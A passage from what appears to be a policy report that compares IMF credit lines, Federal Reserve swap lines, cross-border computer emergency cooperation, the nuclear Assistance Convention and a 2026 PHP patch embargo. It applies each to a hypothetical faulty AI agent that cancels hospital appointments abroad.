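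Colombia was the first country to draw on its Flexible Credit Line, borrowing about $5.4 billion in December 2020. In April 2025 the IMF suspended its access after an assessment of its economy, and Colombia later cancelled the line, as Banco de la República's *Cancellation of the Flexible Credit Line with the International Monetary Fund* records. Campos and Bocanegra, reporting for Reuters, quoted analysts who expected the loss of access to raise the government's borrowing costs and saw signs of this in a bond sale on 15 April. But the sale took place eleven days before the suspension, so investors may have been worried about the same budget problems as the IMF. Even so, a finance minister might hesitate to seek the IMF's public endorsement, knowing that the IMF could publicly withdraw it.

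### Why governments ask late

Asking the IMF for help can do a government serious political damage at home. Voters take the request as a sign that the government has lost control of the economy, and investors take it as a sign that the reserves may be nearly gone. Governments are therefore reluctant to be seen asking for help, which economists call stigma. Many Koreans still call the 1997 financial crisis "the IMF crisis", after the lender rather than the debts that made the loan necessary.

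Evidence that stigma delays requests is mostly indirect, since ministers rarely admit to waiting out of embarrassment. The clearest signs are governments concealing how bad things were. By mid-1997, Thailand's central bank had secretly promised most of its dollar reserves to buyers in future currency deals, and the public learned the full figure only in August, as part of the IMF programme. At the end of November, Korea had about $24 billion in official reserves but could use only about $7 billion, because the central bank had placed much of the rest with Korean banks that could not repay it quickly. These cases show that the IMF may arrive when most of a country's reserves are no longer available. They do not establish that fear of the IMF's conditions was the main motive for concealment, because both governments had an obvious reason to hide the truth from currency traders.

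The IMF's unused credit lines are weaker evidence. In its review of the Short-Term Liquidity Line, a smaller relative of the Flexible Credit Line, the IMF accepts that stigma may put countries off programmes with later conditions, and that some countries worry about stigma even when there are no such conditions. Only Chile ever took out this line, in May 2022, and it switched to a Flexible Credit Line three months later. The Short-Term Liquidity Line will close to new applicants in April 2027. But countries had a good reason to prefer the Flexible Credit Line, which had the same entry test and offered more money for longer. The IMF also found that similar short-term lines from regional funds in Europe, Asia and the Arab world have gone largely unused, which suggests that many governments do not want this sort of insurance from any provider.

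After 1997 Asian governments built up reserves as another way to avoid asking the IMF for help. Korea's official reserves grew from about $20 billion at the end of that year to more than $260 billion ten years later, and those of several neighbours grew on a similar scale. Some of this growth was a by-product of holding down exchange rates to help exporters, but governments clearly also wanted never to need the IMF again. Self-insurance is expensive because governments typically earn less on their reserves than they pay on their debts, and they cannot spend money held in reserve on roads or schools. The IMF's *Review of the Flexible Credit Line, the Short-Term Liquidity Line* (2023) describes relying on reserves instead of the Fund as costly or impossible for most members.

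### Qualifying for help with an AI incident

The case for qualifying for help in advance is even stronger for AI incidents than in finance, because some kinds of help are impossible without it. If the company running the agent kept no activity logs, a visiting specialist cannot recreate them, whatever conditions are attached to the help. Governments that wanted help could require companies to keep these logs for a fixed period, and independent auditors could periodically check that they are complete and quick to retrieve. Each government would also name officials who can approve a request at any hour.

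The IMF only has to assess the country that wants to borrow. In the hospital case, Country A could pass every audit and still lack the foreign company's records, so the home state and the host state would have to qualify as well, even though neither is harmed. Their main reason to do so would be that they might be the affected state next time, which might not persuade a country that is home to most of the big developers.

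A provider would also find it hard to refuse a country that had not qualified, for much the same reason the IMF could not refuse Greece. If the agent were about to reach hospitals in other countries, those countries would want the provider to step in even if A had not qualified. Offering tiers of help would be more believable than threatening to stay away. Any country could receive warnings and basic help, while those that had passed their audits would also get a forensic team and access to company records under terms agreed beforehand. The provider might have to keep the audit results confidential, since publishing a failure would show attackers which countries were vulnerable, but governments would then feel less public pressure to improve.

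Demands made during an emergency could do more harm in AI than in finance. A government that hides a shortage of dollars will eventually miss a payment, but Country A could restore its booking system from a backup, call the failure an ordinary outage and never mention the agent. Its ministers would be tempted to hide the incident this way if asking for help meant a foreign inspection of its health service and a public reprimand, and hospitals elsewhere with the same software would get no warning. The provider could reduce the temptation by attaching no conditions to a report or a first request for help, and by limiting later demands to repairing the flaw and explaining what went wrong. It would have few ways to enforce even those demands, because the help might be over in days, with no second instalment to withhold. It could still deny the country a place in a higher tier next time.

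Korea's experience is a reason to keep all unrelated demands out of the bargain. If Country B released the company's records only after A agreed to open its market to B's AI firms, A might well sign, but other governments would hesitate to tell B about their own incidents.

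## Federal Reserve swap lines and who receives them

The Federal Reserve (Fed) can lend dollars to foreign central banks within days, without requiring policy changes. But it chooses which ones can borrow, and most of the world's central banks have been turned down or have never asked.

### One swap, step by step

Suppose the euro is worth $1.25 and banks in the euro area need dollars for a week but can't borrow them at a reasonable rate. The Fed sends $10 billion to the European Central Bank (ECB) in exchange for €8 billion, and the two agree to reverse the trade a week later at the same exchange rate. The ECB lends the dollars to its banks against the same kinds of collateral it takes for ordinary loans. A week later, the banks repay the ECB, the ECB returns the $10 billion with $7 million in interest (3.6 per cent a year), and the Fed returns the €8 billion. The ECB charges its banks the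 same interest rate the Fed charges it, so it makes no profit.

Fixing the exchange rate at the start protects the Fed if the euro falls. At $1.20 per euro, the Fed's €8 billion would be worth $9.6 billion, but the ECB would still have to pay $10 billion to get its euros back.

The ECB also carries the credit risk, because the Fed is not a party to the ECB's loans, as the Federal Reserve's *Central bank liquidity swaps* explains. If one bank borrows $1 billion of the total and then fails, the ECB still owes the Fed $10 billion, so it has to sell the bank's collateral and buy the missing dollars in the market. If the collateral fetches only $900 million, the ECB loses $100 million. The Fed would lose money only if the ECB failed to pay and the euro had also fallen.

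Telling a sound bank from an unsound one is the hardest part of emergency lending, and under the swap line the ECB does that job. According to *Central Bank Swap Lines* (Bahaj and Reis, 2021), the foreign central bank decides which banks can borrow, chooses the collateral and enforces repayment. It bears any losses, so it has good reason to be careful. The Fed has to assess only the foreign central bank, rather than hundreds of borrowers.

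### The scale in 2008 and 2020

The Fed opened its first lines of this kind in December 2007, with limits of $20 billion for the ECB and $4 billion for the Swiss central bank. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed the following September, and 14 central banks had lines by the end of October. Lending peaked at $586 billion in December 2008, according to Steil's *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. That was about a quarter of the Fed's assets. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*, a briefing for the US Congress, reports no losses on the swaps.

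The Fed moved faster in 2020. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. On 15 March the Fed made borrowing cheaper on its five existing lines, on 19 March it added nine more, and on 20 March the five central banks announced that they would lend dollars daily instead of weekly. Japanese banks borrowed $89 billion on 24 March. The total outstanding reached nearly $450 billion by the end of April, according to Econ Focus (2024), the Richmond Fed's magazine. Japan was the biggest user, at about $225 billion, while Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden never drew on their lines.

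Economists at the New York Fed, whose work the magazine summarises, found that the extra cost of getting dollars abroad stopped rising when the central banks announced daily lending, and began to fall once the first daily loans had gone through. Both the announcement and the loans seem to have helped, but the Fed was also buying government bonds on a huge scale that month, so the swap lines were probably not the only cause.

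### How a swap line caps the price of dollars

A European bank that cannot borrow dollars directly can borrow euros, exchange them for dollars, and agree at the same time to reverse the exchange later. In a calm market, this costs about the same as borrowing dollars directly. Bahaj and Reis note that until 2007 the difference rarely exceeded 0.1 percentage points for more than a few days. After Lehman collapsed, the difference rose sharply and stayed high.

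In theory, a swap line puts a ceiling on this extra cost. Suppose that dollars from the line cost 1 percentage point more than the normal market rate, while banks elsewhere in the market are paying 1.5 points more. A bank can borrow from the line, supply the dollars to the others, and keep half a point at almost no risk. Banks will go on doing this until the extra cost has fallen to 1 point. If x is the extra cost, the ceiling is

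x ≤ (s − m) + (p − d)

where s is the interest rate on the swap line, m the market rate for dollars, p the foreign central bank's policy rate and d the rate it pays on banks' deposits. The second bracket is there because the bank that supplies dollars receives euros for the week and has to deposit them at the ECB, which may pay less than its policy rate. When the two rates are equal, the ceiling is simply the surcharge on the swap line.

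This is difficult to test by comparing prices before and after a line opens, because central banks open lines when markets are already in trouble. Bahaj and Reis instead used the Fed's surprise announcement on 30 November 2011 that it would cut the surcharge from 1 percentage point to 0.5, starting on 5 December. They compared five currencies whose central banks had a swap line against five whose central banks did not, using thousands of price quotes a day from the week before the announcement and the week after the first cheaper loans.

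The average extra cost fell by 0.28 percentage points relative to the currencies without a line. It fell by 0.59 points among the most expensive tenth of quotes. A ceiling should lower the highest quotes most, because it does not affect quotes already well below it.

Ten currencies is a small sample, and Europe's debt crisis was getting worse at the time. The cost of dollars also rose that week in the currencies without a line, which accounts for some of the difference. But Bahaj and Reis found almost the same average effect when they compared November with January, after that rise had disappeared, and the effect was still large when they left out the euro. Denmark provides another check, because the krone is tied to the euro but Denmark's swap line lapsed in February 2010. On 23 trading days between then and the end of 2015, excluding year-ends, the extra cost of dollars in Denmark exceeded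 the cap a line would have set.

There is good evidence that swap lines make dollars cheaper to borrow in a tense market. The evidence on whether they prevent a collapse is less direct, because Bahaj and Reis left out the worst months of 2007–09, when too much was happening at once to separate causes. Fed officials cut the surcharge in 2011 because they thought the old one had attached a stigma to the lines. That stigma is a practical objection to Bagehot's advice to charge a high rate in a panic.

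### Who gets a line

The Federal Reserve (2020) says its swap lines are meant to protect the flow of credit to American households and businesses from financial trouble abroad. Foreign banks own large amounts of American debt and lend to American companies. If they cannot get dollars, they have to sell the debt or stop lending.

The ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland have had permanent lines with no stated limit since 2013. Wang (2026) still counts five such agreements in *The Federal Reserve as the World's Unofficial Central Bank*. Mexico has had a smaller permanent arrangement since the 1990s. Nine central banks had temporary lines in 2008 and again in 2020, when the limit was $60 billion each for Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden, and $30 billion each for Denmark, New Zealand and Norway. The 2020 lines expired in 2021.

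The best evidence of how the Fed chooses recipients comes from a meeting in October 2008, when it approved lines of $30 billion each for Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea. Nathan Sheets, the Fed's director of international finance, argued that these economies were important enough for their troubles to spread to the United States (Federal Reserve, 2008). He added that their policies had been prudent, so their shortage of dollars was mostly due to panic elsewhere. Another official worried that, without a line, these countries might rush to sell their large reserves of bonds issued by American mortgage agencies, which could have raised the cost of mortgages in the United States.

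Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, told the meeting that the United States had an interest in helping these countries but that doing so was "not our obligation". The countries had to accept stricter terms than richer borrowers did. Each could draw at most $5 billion at a time and needed separate approval for each draw. If a country failed to repay, the Fed could take other assets that the country kept in New York.

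The Fed sets interest rates on its own, but it consulted the US Treasury and the State Department about these lines. Both agreed on the four countries, and both warned that offering lines to more countries could bring a flood of requests and political pressure. Sheets suggested sending other countries to the IMF, even though he had just explained that the chosen four were very reluctant to go there.

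At least seven central banks asked for a swap line and did not get one. *Drawing the line* (Sahasrabuddhe, 2019) names those of Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey. India's case is the most puzzling. Its economy was worth more than a trillion dollars, and American banks had more at stake there than in Brazil, which received a line and which one Fed official called "the dodgiest of the lot". A governor of India's central bank later described its exclusion as "virtual apartheid".

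Researchers disagree about what the chosen countries had in common. Aizenman and Pasricha (2010), in *Selective Swap Arrangements and the Global Financial Crisis*, found that American banks' exposure best explained which four emerging markets received lines. Sahasrabuddhe replies that this exposure cannot explain why Brazil got a line and India did not. She points out that India restricted flows of money across its borders and wanted to reform international financial institutions, while Brazil was more open, more content with American leadership, and about to chair a meeting of the G20.

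Sahasrabuddhe also ran a statistical test on 129 economies. An economy fully open to foreign finance had about a 20 per cent chance of receiving a swap line, compared with about 3 per cent for a mostly closed one. I would not put much weight on these numbers.

The test groups countries that never asked for a swap line with those the Fed refused. It also doesn't control for a country's wealth, although rich countries tend to be more open.

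*Central bank swaps in the age of Covid-19* (Aizenman, Ito and Pasricha, 2021) found that close trade ties and formal military alliances with the United States predicted access in 2020, whereas financial ties had mattered in 2008. But the Fed reopened lines with the same nine central banks as in 2008, so it may have reused its old list. The studies could be describing the same few countries in different ways. Each finds that some tie to the United States was the deciding factor, and none identifies the borrower's need as decisive.

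Countries without a swap line also benefited. The working paper *Central Bank Swap Arrangements in the COVID-19 Crisis* (2021) reports that when the biggest central banks lent out their dollars in 2020, government borrowing costs also fell in other economies, including vulnerable ones. On 31 March 2020 the Fed also opened a facility that lets central banks with accounts at the New York Fed temporarily exchange US government bonds for dollars, whether or not they have a swap line. This avoids an awkward choice between countries, but it helps only those that already own the bonds.

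### China, Argentina and the position in 2026

China's central bank has signed swap lines with more than 40 partners since 2009. Steil reports that 13 of the 17 countries that have drawn on them did so to strengthen their reserves, although the lines' official purpose is to support trade and the use of China's currency, the renminbi. These swaps cost much more than the Fed's, and borrowers often renew them for years. Pakistan has drawn on its line every year since 2013, and the amount grew from $820 million to $4.3 billion in 2025. It used much of the money to repay foreign debts, particularly to Chinese state lenders, so China was partly rescuing its own banks.

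Goda, Mühlich and Fritz (2025) argue that the Fed gives swap lines to countries whose dollar borrowing affects American financial stability, and that the countries it excludes rely on alternatives such as China's swap lines. Argentina, for example, used renminbi from its Chinese line in 2023 to pay the IMF and avoid a default.

In October 2025 Argentina also obtained a $20 billion swap line from the US Treasury. Unlike the Fed, the Treasury cannot create dollars, and Steil describes such lines as secured loans in the form of swaps. President Donald Trump openly tied US support to Argentina's legislative elections that month, saying that the United States would not be generous if President Javier Milei's side lost. Argentina would have had little chance of qualifying under the Fed's 2008 criteria, which included a record of prudent policy.

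On 31 July 2026 the US Treasury and Japan's finance ministry jointly bought yen to support the currency. Two days later the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called on the Fed to raise the $60 billion limit on what each country can borrow from it against US government bonds. Japan then announced plans to borrow this way to pay for more yen purchases. *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2026), a commentary on the economics website Money, Banking and Financial Markets, objected that a higher limit would give a foreign government short-term control over the size of the Fed's balance sheet.

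Some foreign officials fear that the Fed might not supply dollars in a future crisis, according to *What are Federal Reserve swap lines*, a guide from the American think tank Brookings. The ECB has been making euros easier to borrow. Steil's guide describes a plan to let nearly all foreign central banks borrow euros against good euro assets from the third quarter of 2026. In November the ECB was also preparing to review its swap lines, according to *ECB to review swap line framework over coming months* (Koroes, 2026). An official acknowledged that such lines are linked to wider use of the euro abroad.

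### A country that is home to AI companies

The Fed's record suggests that a state that controls a scarce resource will share it quickly when its own economy is exposed, and that other countries have no claim on it. Suppose Country B, the home state in the hospital case, has most of the leading AI developers, as well as the cloud companies that rent out computers to run their systems. If the agent were also cancelling appointments in B, officials there would probably act the same day. If only Country A's clinics were affected, A would have to rely on goodwill, and India's experience shows that even a very large economy can be refused.

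B might be exposed to AI faults in other countries more often than the United States is exposed to their financial problems. A bad loan in Peru does not make loans in Ohio go bad, but people in many countries use copies of the same AI model, so a fault that appears in A could appear in B the next day. B would therefore want to know what had happened in A even if A were small and poor. But B could get most of what it needed by questioning the company privately, and could fix the fault at home without telling A much. Unlike the Fed, B would also have a reason to hold back, because the records that A needs might later help A's hospitals sue the company.

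The ECB's role in a swap would be worth copying. A could name one agency to check which hospitals' requests were genuine, receive the company's records and take responsibility for any leak. B would then have to judge only that agency, and could do so before an emergency. But B would hold no collateral and would have to rely more on trust than the Fed does, so it would probably offer standing arrangements to a few close allies first.

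A country outside that group could try to prepare for emergencies, as central banks do by holding US government bonds. For example, it could require companies whose agents use its public services to leave sealed copies of their activity records with a neutral keeper, to be opened only in an emergency. A country with a large market could probably insist on this, but if the market is small, companies might block their agents from its services instead, which would at least protect its booking system.

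Without such a store of records, A would suffer more from a refusal than India did from the Fed's. India had large dollar reserves to spend, and Argentina could pay the IMF in renminbi. No other country could give A a substitute for the activity records of a company in B.

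## Computer emergency teams and cyber assistance between states

Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) help each other every day, usually without a treaty or a fee. When a country cannot handle an attack alone, other governments sometimes also send specialists.

### From the Morris worm to a global forum

On 2 November 1988 a self-copying program, or worm, began to spread through the internet, which then linked mainly American universities and research centres. It infected thousands of computers and kept them too busy to do their normal work or pass on messages. Its author, a graduate student named Robert Morris, had meant it as a harmless experiment. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of the early emergency teams, describes how computer scientists worked around the clock for two days to stop it. They mostly phoned and e-mailed people they already knew, and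 sometimes wondered whether a program offered as a fix was really another virus.

The US Defense Department's research agency soon set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University as a single, round-the-clock contact point. The department announced it on 6 December, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week, four people were working there part-time. Some early staff knew nothing about computer security. They took down the details and passed them to specialists who worked more regular hours. An AI emergency service could divide its work the same way, since far more people can take an accurate report than can explain how a model behaves.

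In October 1989 another worm, known as WANK, infected computers around the world. Scientists at different sites analysed it separately, and because of small errors in their work they didn't realise they were all studying the same program. Countries that separately investigated a failure of the same AI agent could easily repeat this mistake. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, traces its founding to the WANK worm. CERT/CC and ten other teams formed the group in 1990 and gave it its present name two years later.

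FIRST was slow to become a global forum. Nine of its first eleven members were US government agencies, and 42 of its 59 members were still American in 1996. Teams from Japan and South Korea joined in 1998, South American teams in 2002 and African teams in 2010. By about 2018 it had 387 teams in 83 countries, fewer than half the world's countries. A country outside the forum can write to a foreign team, but it has no member to vouch for it.

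### How a request passes between teams

Suppose the national team in Country A has traced the cancelled hospital appointments to servers in Country C. It looks up C's national team in a directory of contact points and calls the duty officer. It then sends the evidence by encrypted e-mail, digitally signed so that C's team can check who sent it.

A marks the message to show how far C may pass it on. Most teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains:

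- Red information is only for the individuals who receive it.
- Amber information may go to people who need it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients. A stricter version excludes the clients.
- Green information may circulate among security specialists but not in public.
- Clear information may go to anyone.

The label A chooses affects what help it can get. If A marks the message red, C's team cannot show it to the company that runs the data centre, the only party that can disconnect the servers quickly. If A marks it green, the AI company's customers and competitors may hear about the fault before the company has fixed it. The labels have no legal force of their own, but a team that ignores them will probably receive less information in future.

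The evidence consists largely of indicators, technical traces that let others recognise the same activity. They include network addresses, website names and file fingerprints (short codes calculated from a file's contents). A would send the addresses that the cancellations came from. It would include exact times, because a cloud company may give the same address to another customer an hour later. C's team can use the addresses and times to find the right data centre, and teams in other countries can search their own records for the same addresses.

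A can then make a takedown request, asking C's team to get whatever is causing the harm removed or disconnected. C's team usually passes this to the hosting company, because many national teams have no power to order a disconnection. The team should also ask the company to save its records first, since shutting down a server can destroy evidence. If the company refuses, A needs help from C's police or courts, as governments do when they dismantle a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

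This works best against something with no honest use, such as a fake bank website, because the company in C has little reason to protect a customer who runs one. But the company would hesitate to cut off the AI agent's developer, which is a legitimate, paying customer.

### Trust without a duty

C's team normally has no legal duty to answer a foreign team. CERT/CC helped foreign teams get started largely because hackers around the world were attacking American networks and it needed contacts abroad. In 1991 two hackers in Denmark tried to break into NASA computers. NASA contacted CERT/CC and the computing centre that ran Denmark's research network, and the centre identified the hackers with help from CERT/CC and the Danish police. The case led to the creation of an emergency team for the Danish network, and the team soon joined FIRST.

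Australia had a stronger incentive because NASA was helping to pay for its internet connection. When hackers used computers at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites in 1992, the universities could have lost money by doing nothing. They stopped the hackers and, after the Australian government refused them funding, started an emergency team on a tiny budget.

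FIRST tried to extend this cooperation to people who had never met. At first, an existing member had to nominate a new team, and two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. The team also had to describe whom it served and how it kept messages secure. By 2018 applicants needed two sponsors and a site visit, according to FIRST. Much of the trust still came from small meetings and the dinners afterwards. Slayton and Clarke conclude that some parts of the system became global while others stayed regional, because people built relationships with those nearby.

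Such informal exchange is fast because an analyst can often help a trusted colleague without asking a minister. But it depends on each team expecting to need the other one day, and it is harder when the information belongs to a company. In 1997 a FIRST task force worried that commercial teams would struggle to cooperate because they were competitors and had signed strict confidentiality agreements with their clients. An AI company's engineers could be on good terms with A's national team and still need a lawyer's permission to send it the agent's activity records.

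### Three rescues in 2022

In April 2022 Conti, a criminal gang that researchers believe worked from Russia, attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware, which scrambles files so that criminals can demand payment to restore them. The gang got in on 11 April. The technology ministry, which led the response, learned of the attack six days later, when its staff and the national emergency team found the gang's claims on the dark web.

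The ministry quickly asked Spain, the United States and Israel for help, as Lostri and Wood (2023) report in *The Role of International Assistance in Cyber Incident Response*. Spain, which already had a cooperation agreement with Costa Rica, sent a technical team and 100,000 licences for a tool that blocks ransomware. Israel supplied intelligence. The United States gave technical support and offered a reward of up to $10 million for information about the gang's leaders. Microsoft and Cisco provided free tools.

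By 8 May, officials thought they had the attack under control. On 31 May another gang, Hive, used stolen passwords to attack the social security fund, which runs the public health service. According to local reports, this attack hit 759 of the fund's 1,500 servers. The government had spent more than $24 million on its response by June, and eight months after the attack it had not fully restored its systems. The United States promised $25 million in March 2023, following a direct request from one president to the other, according to CyberScoop's *White House announces $25 million in cybersecurity aid to Costa Rica*. Most of the American money therefore came too late for the emergency and went towards preventing future attacks.

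Albania relied more on private companies at first. After Iranian state hackers took many of its public services offline in July 2022, it hired the American companies Mandiant and Microsoft to investigate, according to the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran their own investigation. In September the hackers attacked again, hitting a system that handles passport checks.

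US Cyber Command, the American military's computer network command, then sent about two dozen people to Albania for three months. The Record's *Iran-linked incidents spurred Cyber Command to send 'hunt forward' team to Albania* reports that the hackers had been inside Albania's networks for more than a year, according to CISA. The United States later gave Albania a grant, which CyberScoop puts at $25 million and Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023) at $50 million.

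Montenegro got foreign specialists sooner. An attack in late August 2022 infected 150 computers at 12 state bodies, according to SC Media. France sent a team on 27 August, and an FBI team had arrived by 1 September. A Montenegrin minister said he had invited the FBI team. The Record's *FBI and French officials arrive in Montenegro to investigate ransomware attack* quotes him as saying that the attack was still going on and that he could not predict when services would return. Montenegro's security agency suspected Russia, but a criminal group called Cuba claimed part of the attack. The total cost is unclear.

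The governments mostly turned to allies and companies they already knew. Specialists could reach them within days, but recovery took much longer. In Vanuatu, hackers paralysed the government network in November 2022, after a week in which officials had blamed the first failures on bad weather. About three and a half weeks later, the government had restored 70 per cent of its servers with Australian help.

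Lostri and Wood conclude that Costa Rica and Vanuatu would have suffered more without foreign help. That is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from officials who asked for the help or provided it, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Another reason for caution is that Costa Rica and Albania both suffered new damage after the first helpers had started work, because stopping one attack did not remove every weakness or recover every stolen password. The first help mainly gave the governments more time, as emergency loans do for individual banks.

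### What helpers gain

Cyber Command calls missions like the one in Albania "hunt forward" operations. Its specialists search a partner's networks for intruders and study the intruders' methods. With the partner's permission, they share what they learn with US government agencies and companies, which can then block the same methods. By March 2023, Cyber Command had run 44 of these missions in 22 countries, on nearly 70 networks. Congress had authorised an extra $44 million for the programme the previous year, probably in part because the missions also help protect American networks.

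Aid also serves foreign policy. An American official told CyberScoop that the money for Costa Rica made sense given competition with China and support for allies against Russia. In the Associated Press' *Costa Rica, 'under assault' is a troubling test case on ransomware attacks* (2022), Paul Rosenzweig, a former US homeland security official, called the country a test of what the United States owes friendly governments. Like the Federal Reserve's swap lines, this help was available to countries whose troubles mattered to the United States.

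A country that invites a foreign military into its networks risks letting it learn too much. U.S. Cyber Command's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023) describes several limits on the Albanian mission. Albania chose which networks the Americans searched, its staff sat beside them, and the findings could be shared only with its consent. The Americans looked for intruders but left the Albanians to remove them. These rules are sensible, but this is Cyber Command's account of its own conduct. A country with few specialists would also find it hard to check what its visitors had copied.

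If Country A invited specialists from Country B, where the AI company is based, it would need similar limits. The specialists might see patients' records and would certainly learn which hospitals had badly protected booking systems. Country A could give them a copy of the system with the names removed and forbid them to use the findings in trade talks or lawsuits. Country B would want Country A to promise secrecy in return.

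### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The European Union has tried to make emergency help less dependent on personal contacts. Its Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created a reserve of private companies that promise in advance to help with serious incidents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, hires the companies and checks who controls them, according to its *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*. A government with an emergency can therefore get help without first finding a company and negotiating a contract.

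Member states, EU institutions and some non-EU countries can ask for this help. The non-EU countries must take part in the Digital Europe Programme, the EU fund that pays for the Reserve, and their agreements with the EU must allow it. The help can go to organisations in important sectors such as health and energy. If several requests arrive together, the Act ranks them mainly by the severity of the incident, the kind of organisation affected, the risk that it will spread across borders, and what the applicant has already done in response. Member states have priority in a tie. The agency has up to 48 hours to answer, so a hospital would still have to manage without the Reserve for the first day or two.

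The Reserve's budget is €36 million over three years. That is about €440,000 a year for each of the 27 member states if none of it goes to other countries. At the exchange rate in MLex's *Enisa takes charge of EU Cybersecurity Reserve, receives EUR36 million funding* (2025), Costa Rica's spending by June 2022 would have used up more than half of the three-year total. The comparison is a little unfair because Costa Rica's figure includes rebuilding, while the Reserve pays mainly for the emergency response. Even so, the budget is clearly too small for several large attacks at once.

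The Reserve can avoid wasting money in quiet years by letting countries use specialists' time not needed for emergencies on preparation, such as testing their defences. An undrawn IMF credit line only ties up lending capacity. An AI provider could copy the Reserve by having its specialists check hospitals' records and run drills between emergencies. MLex reported that the Reserve was due to start work by late 2025, and there is still little public evidence of how it performs in emergencies.

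If A were an EU member, it could probably ask for the Reserve's help even though the agent's fault was an accident. EU law defines a cybersecurity incident by its effect on data and services, whether or not anyone intended harm. The companies could help restore the booking system and close the flaw. But they would have no right to the developer's records and no authority over servers outside the EU.

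### UN norms and the nuclear Assistance Convention

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on eleven norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all countries to follow them. Under one norm, states should "respond to appropriate requests for assistance" when malicious activity hits another country's critical infrastructure. They should also respond to requests to reduce such activity when it comes from their own territory. Under another norm, states should not harm another country's authorised emergency teams or use their own teams to attack anyone.

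The protection for emergency teams matters because teams will not open their networks to one another if they suspect an attack. But the norms are voluntary, and a state can respond to a request by declining it. They also fit the hospital case badly, because both parts of the norm on assistance concern malicious acts and the company in B meant no harm. C could reasonably argue that the norm doesn't apply to a faulty product.

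The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency avoids this problem. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and more than 120 countries have joined. A member can ask for help wherever the accident began and whatever caused it. It can ask another member directly or go through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which passes on requests and keeps a list of experts and equipment that countries have offered.

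The treaty settles in advance several questions that would otherwise delay a rescue:

| Question | Rule in the nuclear convention | The same rule in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | The country that needs help, which must describe what it needs | A asks B for specialists and explains what the agent is doing |
| Who directs the work? | The country receiving help, on its own territory; the helper supervises its own staff and equipment | A decides which hospitals come first, and a team leader from B manages B's specialists |
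| Who pays? | The country receiving help, unless the helper offers it free | A pays B's costs, or B waives them |
| Can anyone sue the helpers? | The country receiving help gives them immunity for acts done on duty and handles most claims, except for deliberate wrongdoing | A patient harmed by a failed repair claims from A |

Under the nuclear convention, a state deciding whether to charge for its help must consider where the accident began and the needs of poorer countries and those with no nuclear facilities. An AI treaty could include a similar rule for countries that have no AI industry but suffer from its mistakes. The convention also requires both sides to protect confidential information and use it only for the agreed assistance. That is stricter than the arrangement in Albania, where the United States could use what it learned for its own defence if Albania agreed.

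The immunity rule would need careful wording. Country A might have to protect the AI company's engineers from lawsuits over their repair work, or they would refuse to work on the booking system. That protection should not cover the original cancellations, because a company could escape liability for them by sending engineers to help. Even the nuclear convention's members could not all agree on these protections, and a country can opt out of some of them when it joins.

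A member of the convention that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. The convention also gives A authority only over work on its own territory. A treaty on AI incidents would have to add duties for B to obtain the company's records and for C to act on the servers, and governments would probably resist those duties most.

### The PHP patches of October 2026

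About 70 per cent of websites run on PHP, a programming language for web servers. In October 2026 the volunteers and small staff who maintain it fixed two flaws that could let an attacker without a password run programs on a server. They had to get the repair to a huge number of operators before attackers learned how to use the flaws.

An audit found one of the PHP flaws in 2024, but nobody knew then how to use it to take over a server. PHP's security team decides by consensus, and Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the team could not agree on a repair because each option might break other software. The flaws became urgent after the security firm Calif used AI to help build working attacks. The maintainers then set up an embargo under which the largest web hosts would receive the fixes early and keep them secret until the public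 release at 14:00 GMT on 21 October.

On 20 October, a day before the planned disclosure, someone posted the flaws' reference numbers on a public forum, along with the versions of PHP at risk and the wrong release date. Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that the EU's emergency team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations to prepare. The EU team advised those unable to install the fix at once to consider taking their servers off public networks. The fixes came out at 13:40, twenty minutes ahead of schedule, according to a joint statement quoted in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

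The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, also accused the software company Chainguard of breaking the embargo by shipping fixes to its customers before the agreed time. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not withstand scrutiny. However, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first known attack attempts to 17 October, before the forum post, so someone clearly knew about the flaws by then. This shows how difficult it is to ask companies to leave their customers exposed while others are already protected, though it does not make Chainguard's own evidence sound.

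The feared wave of break-ins did not follow. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, thinks the embargo largely held and early access for the big hosts probably prevented many attacks. But luck played a part, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Companies and governments still took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers took control of 25 servers.

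The PHP incident tested how well emergency teams could warn the public, but it was a poor test of rescue because no government had to wait for another to send specialists or release records. Official warnings went out within about a day of the leak. The maintainers had one fix that worked for everyone, though some operators struggled to use it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes people spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP and whether the fix had been installed. Giving the biggest hosts early access protected the most websites per confidential message, but it left small operators, who often have the least help, until last.

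### When the fault is in an AI model

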